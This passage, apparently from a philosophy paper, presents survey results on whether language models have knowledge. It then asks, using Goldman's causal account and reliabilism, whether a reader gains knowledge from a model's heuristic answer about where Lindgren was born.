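Someone could also reject the question because language models don't believe anything and so can't know anything. On this view, a model's strong preference for one answer is no more a belief than a thermometer's reading is. In the survey, 54% of the philosophers said language models don't have knowledge now and 11% said they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. Such models could have knowledge in theory, according to 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know, so the doubts aren't mainly about machines or animals as such.

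If models have no beliefs, neither their recalled answers nor their heuristic ones count as knowledge, and no experiment on recall could change that. But readers do have beliefs, and they can learn Lincoln's birth year from an encyclopedia even though it has none. So we can still ask whether a reader comes to know where Lindgren was born when a model answers "Sweden".

Suppose a reader thinks the answer rests on what people have written about Lindgren, but the model based the answer on Lindgren's name. By Goldman's standard, the reader's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because she is wrong about an important link between the fact and her belief, like the man who overlooked the "not" in his newspaper. A reliabilist would be more lenient, provided that the model's answers to questions of this kind are nearly always right. Neither Goldman's standard nor reliabilism requires us to decide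 whether the model itself believes anything.
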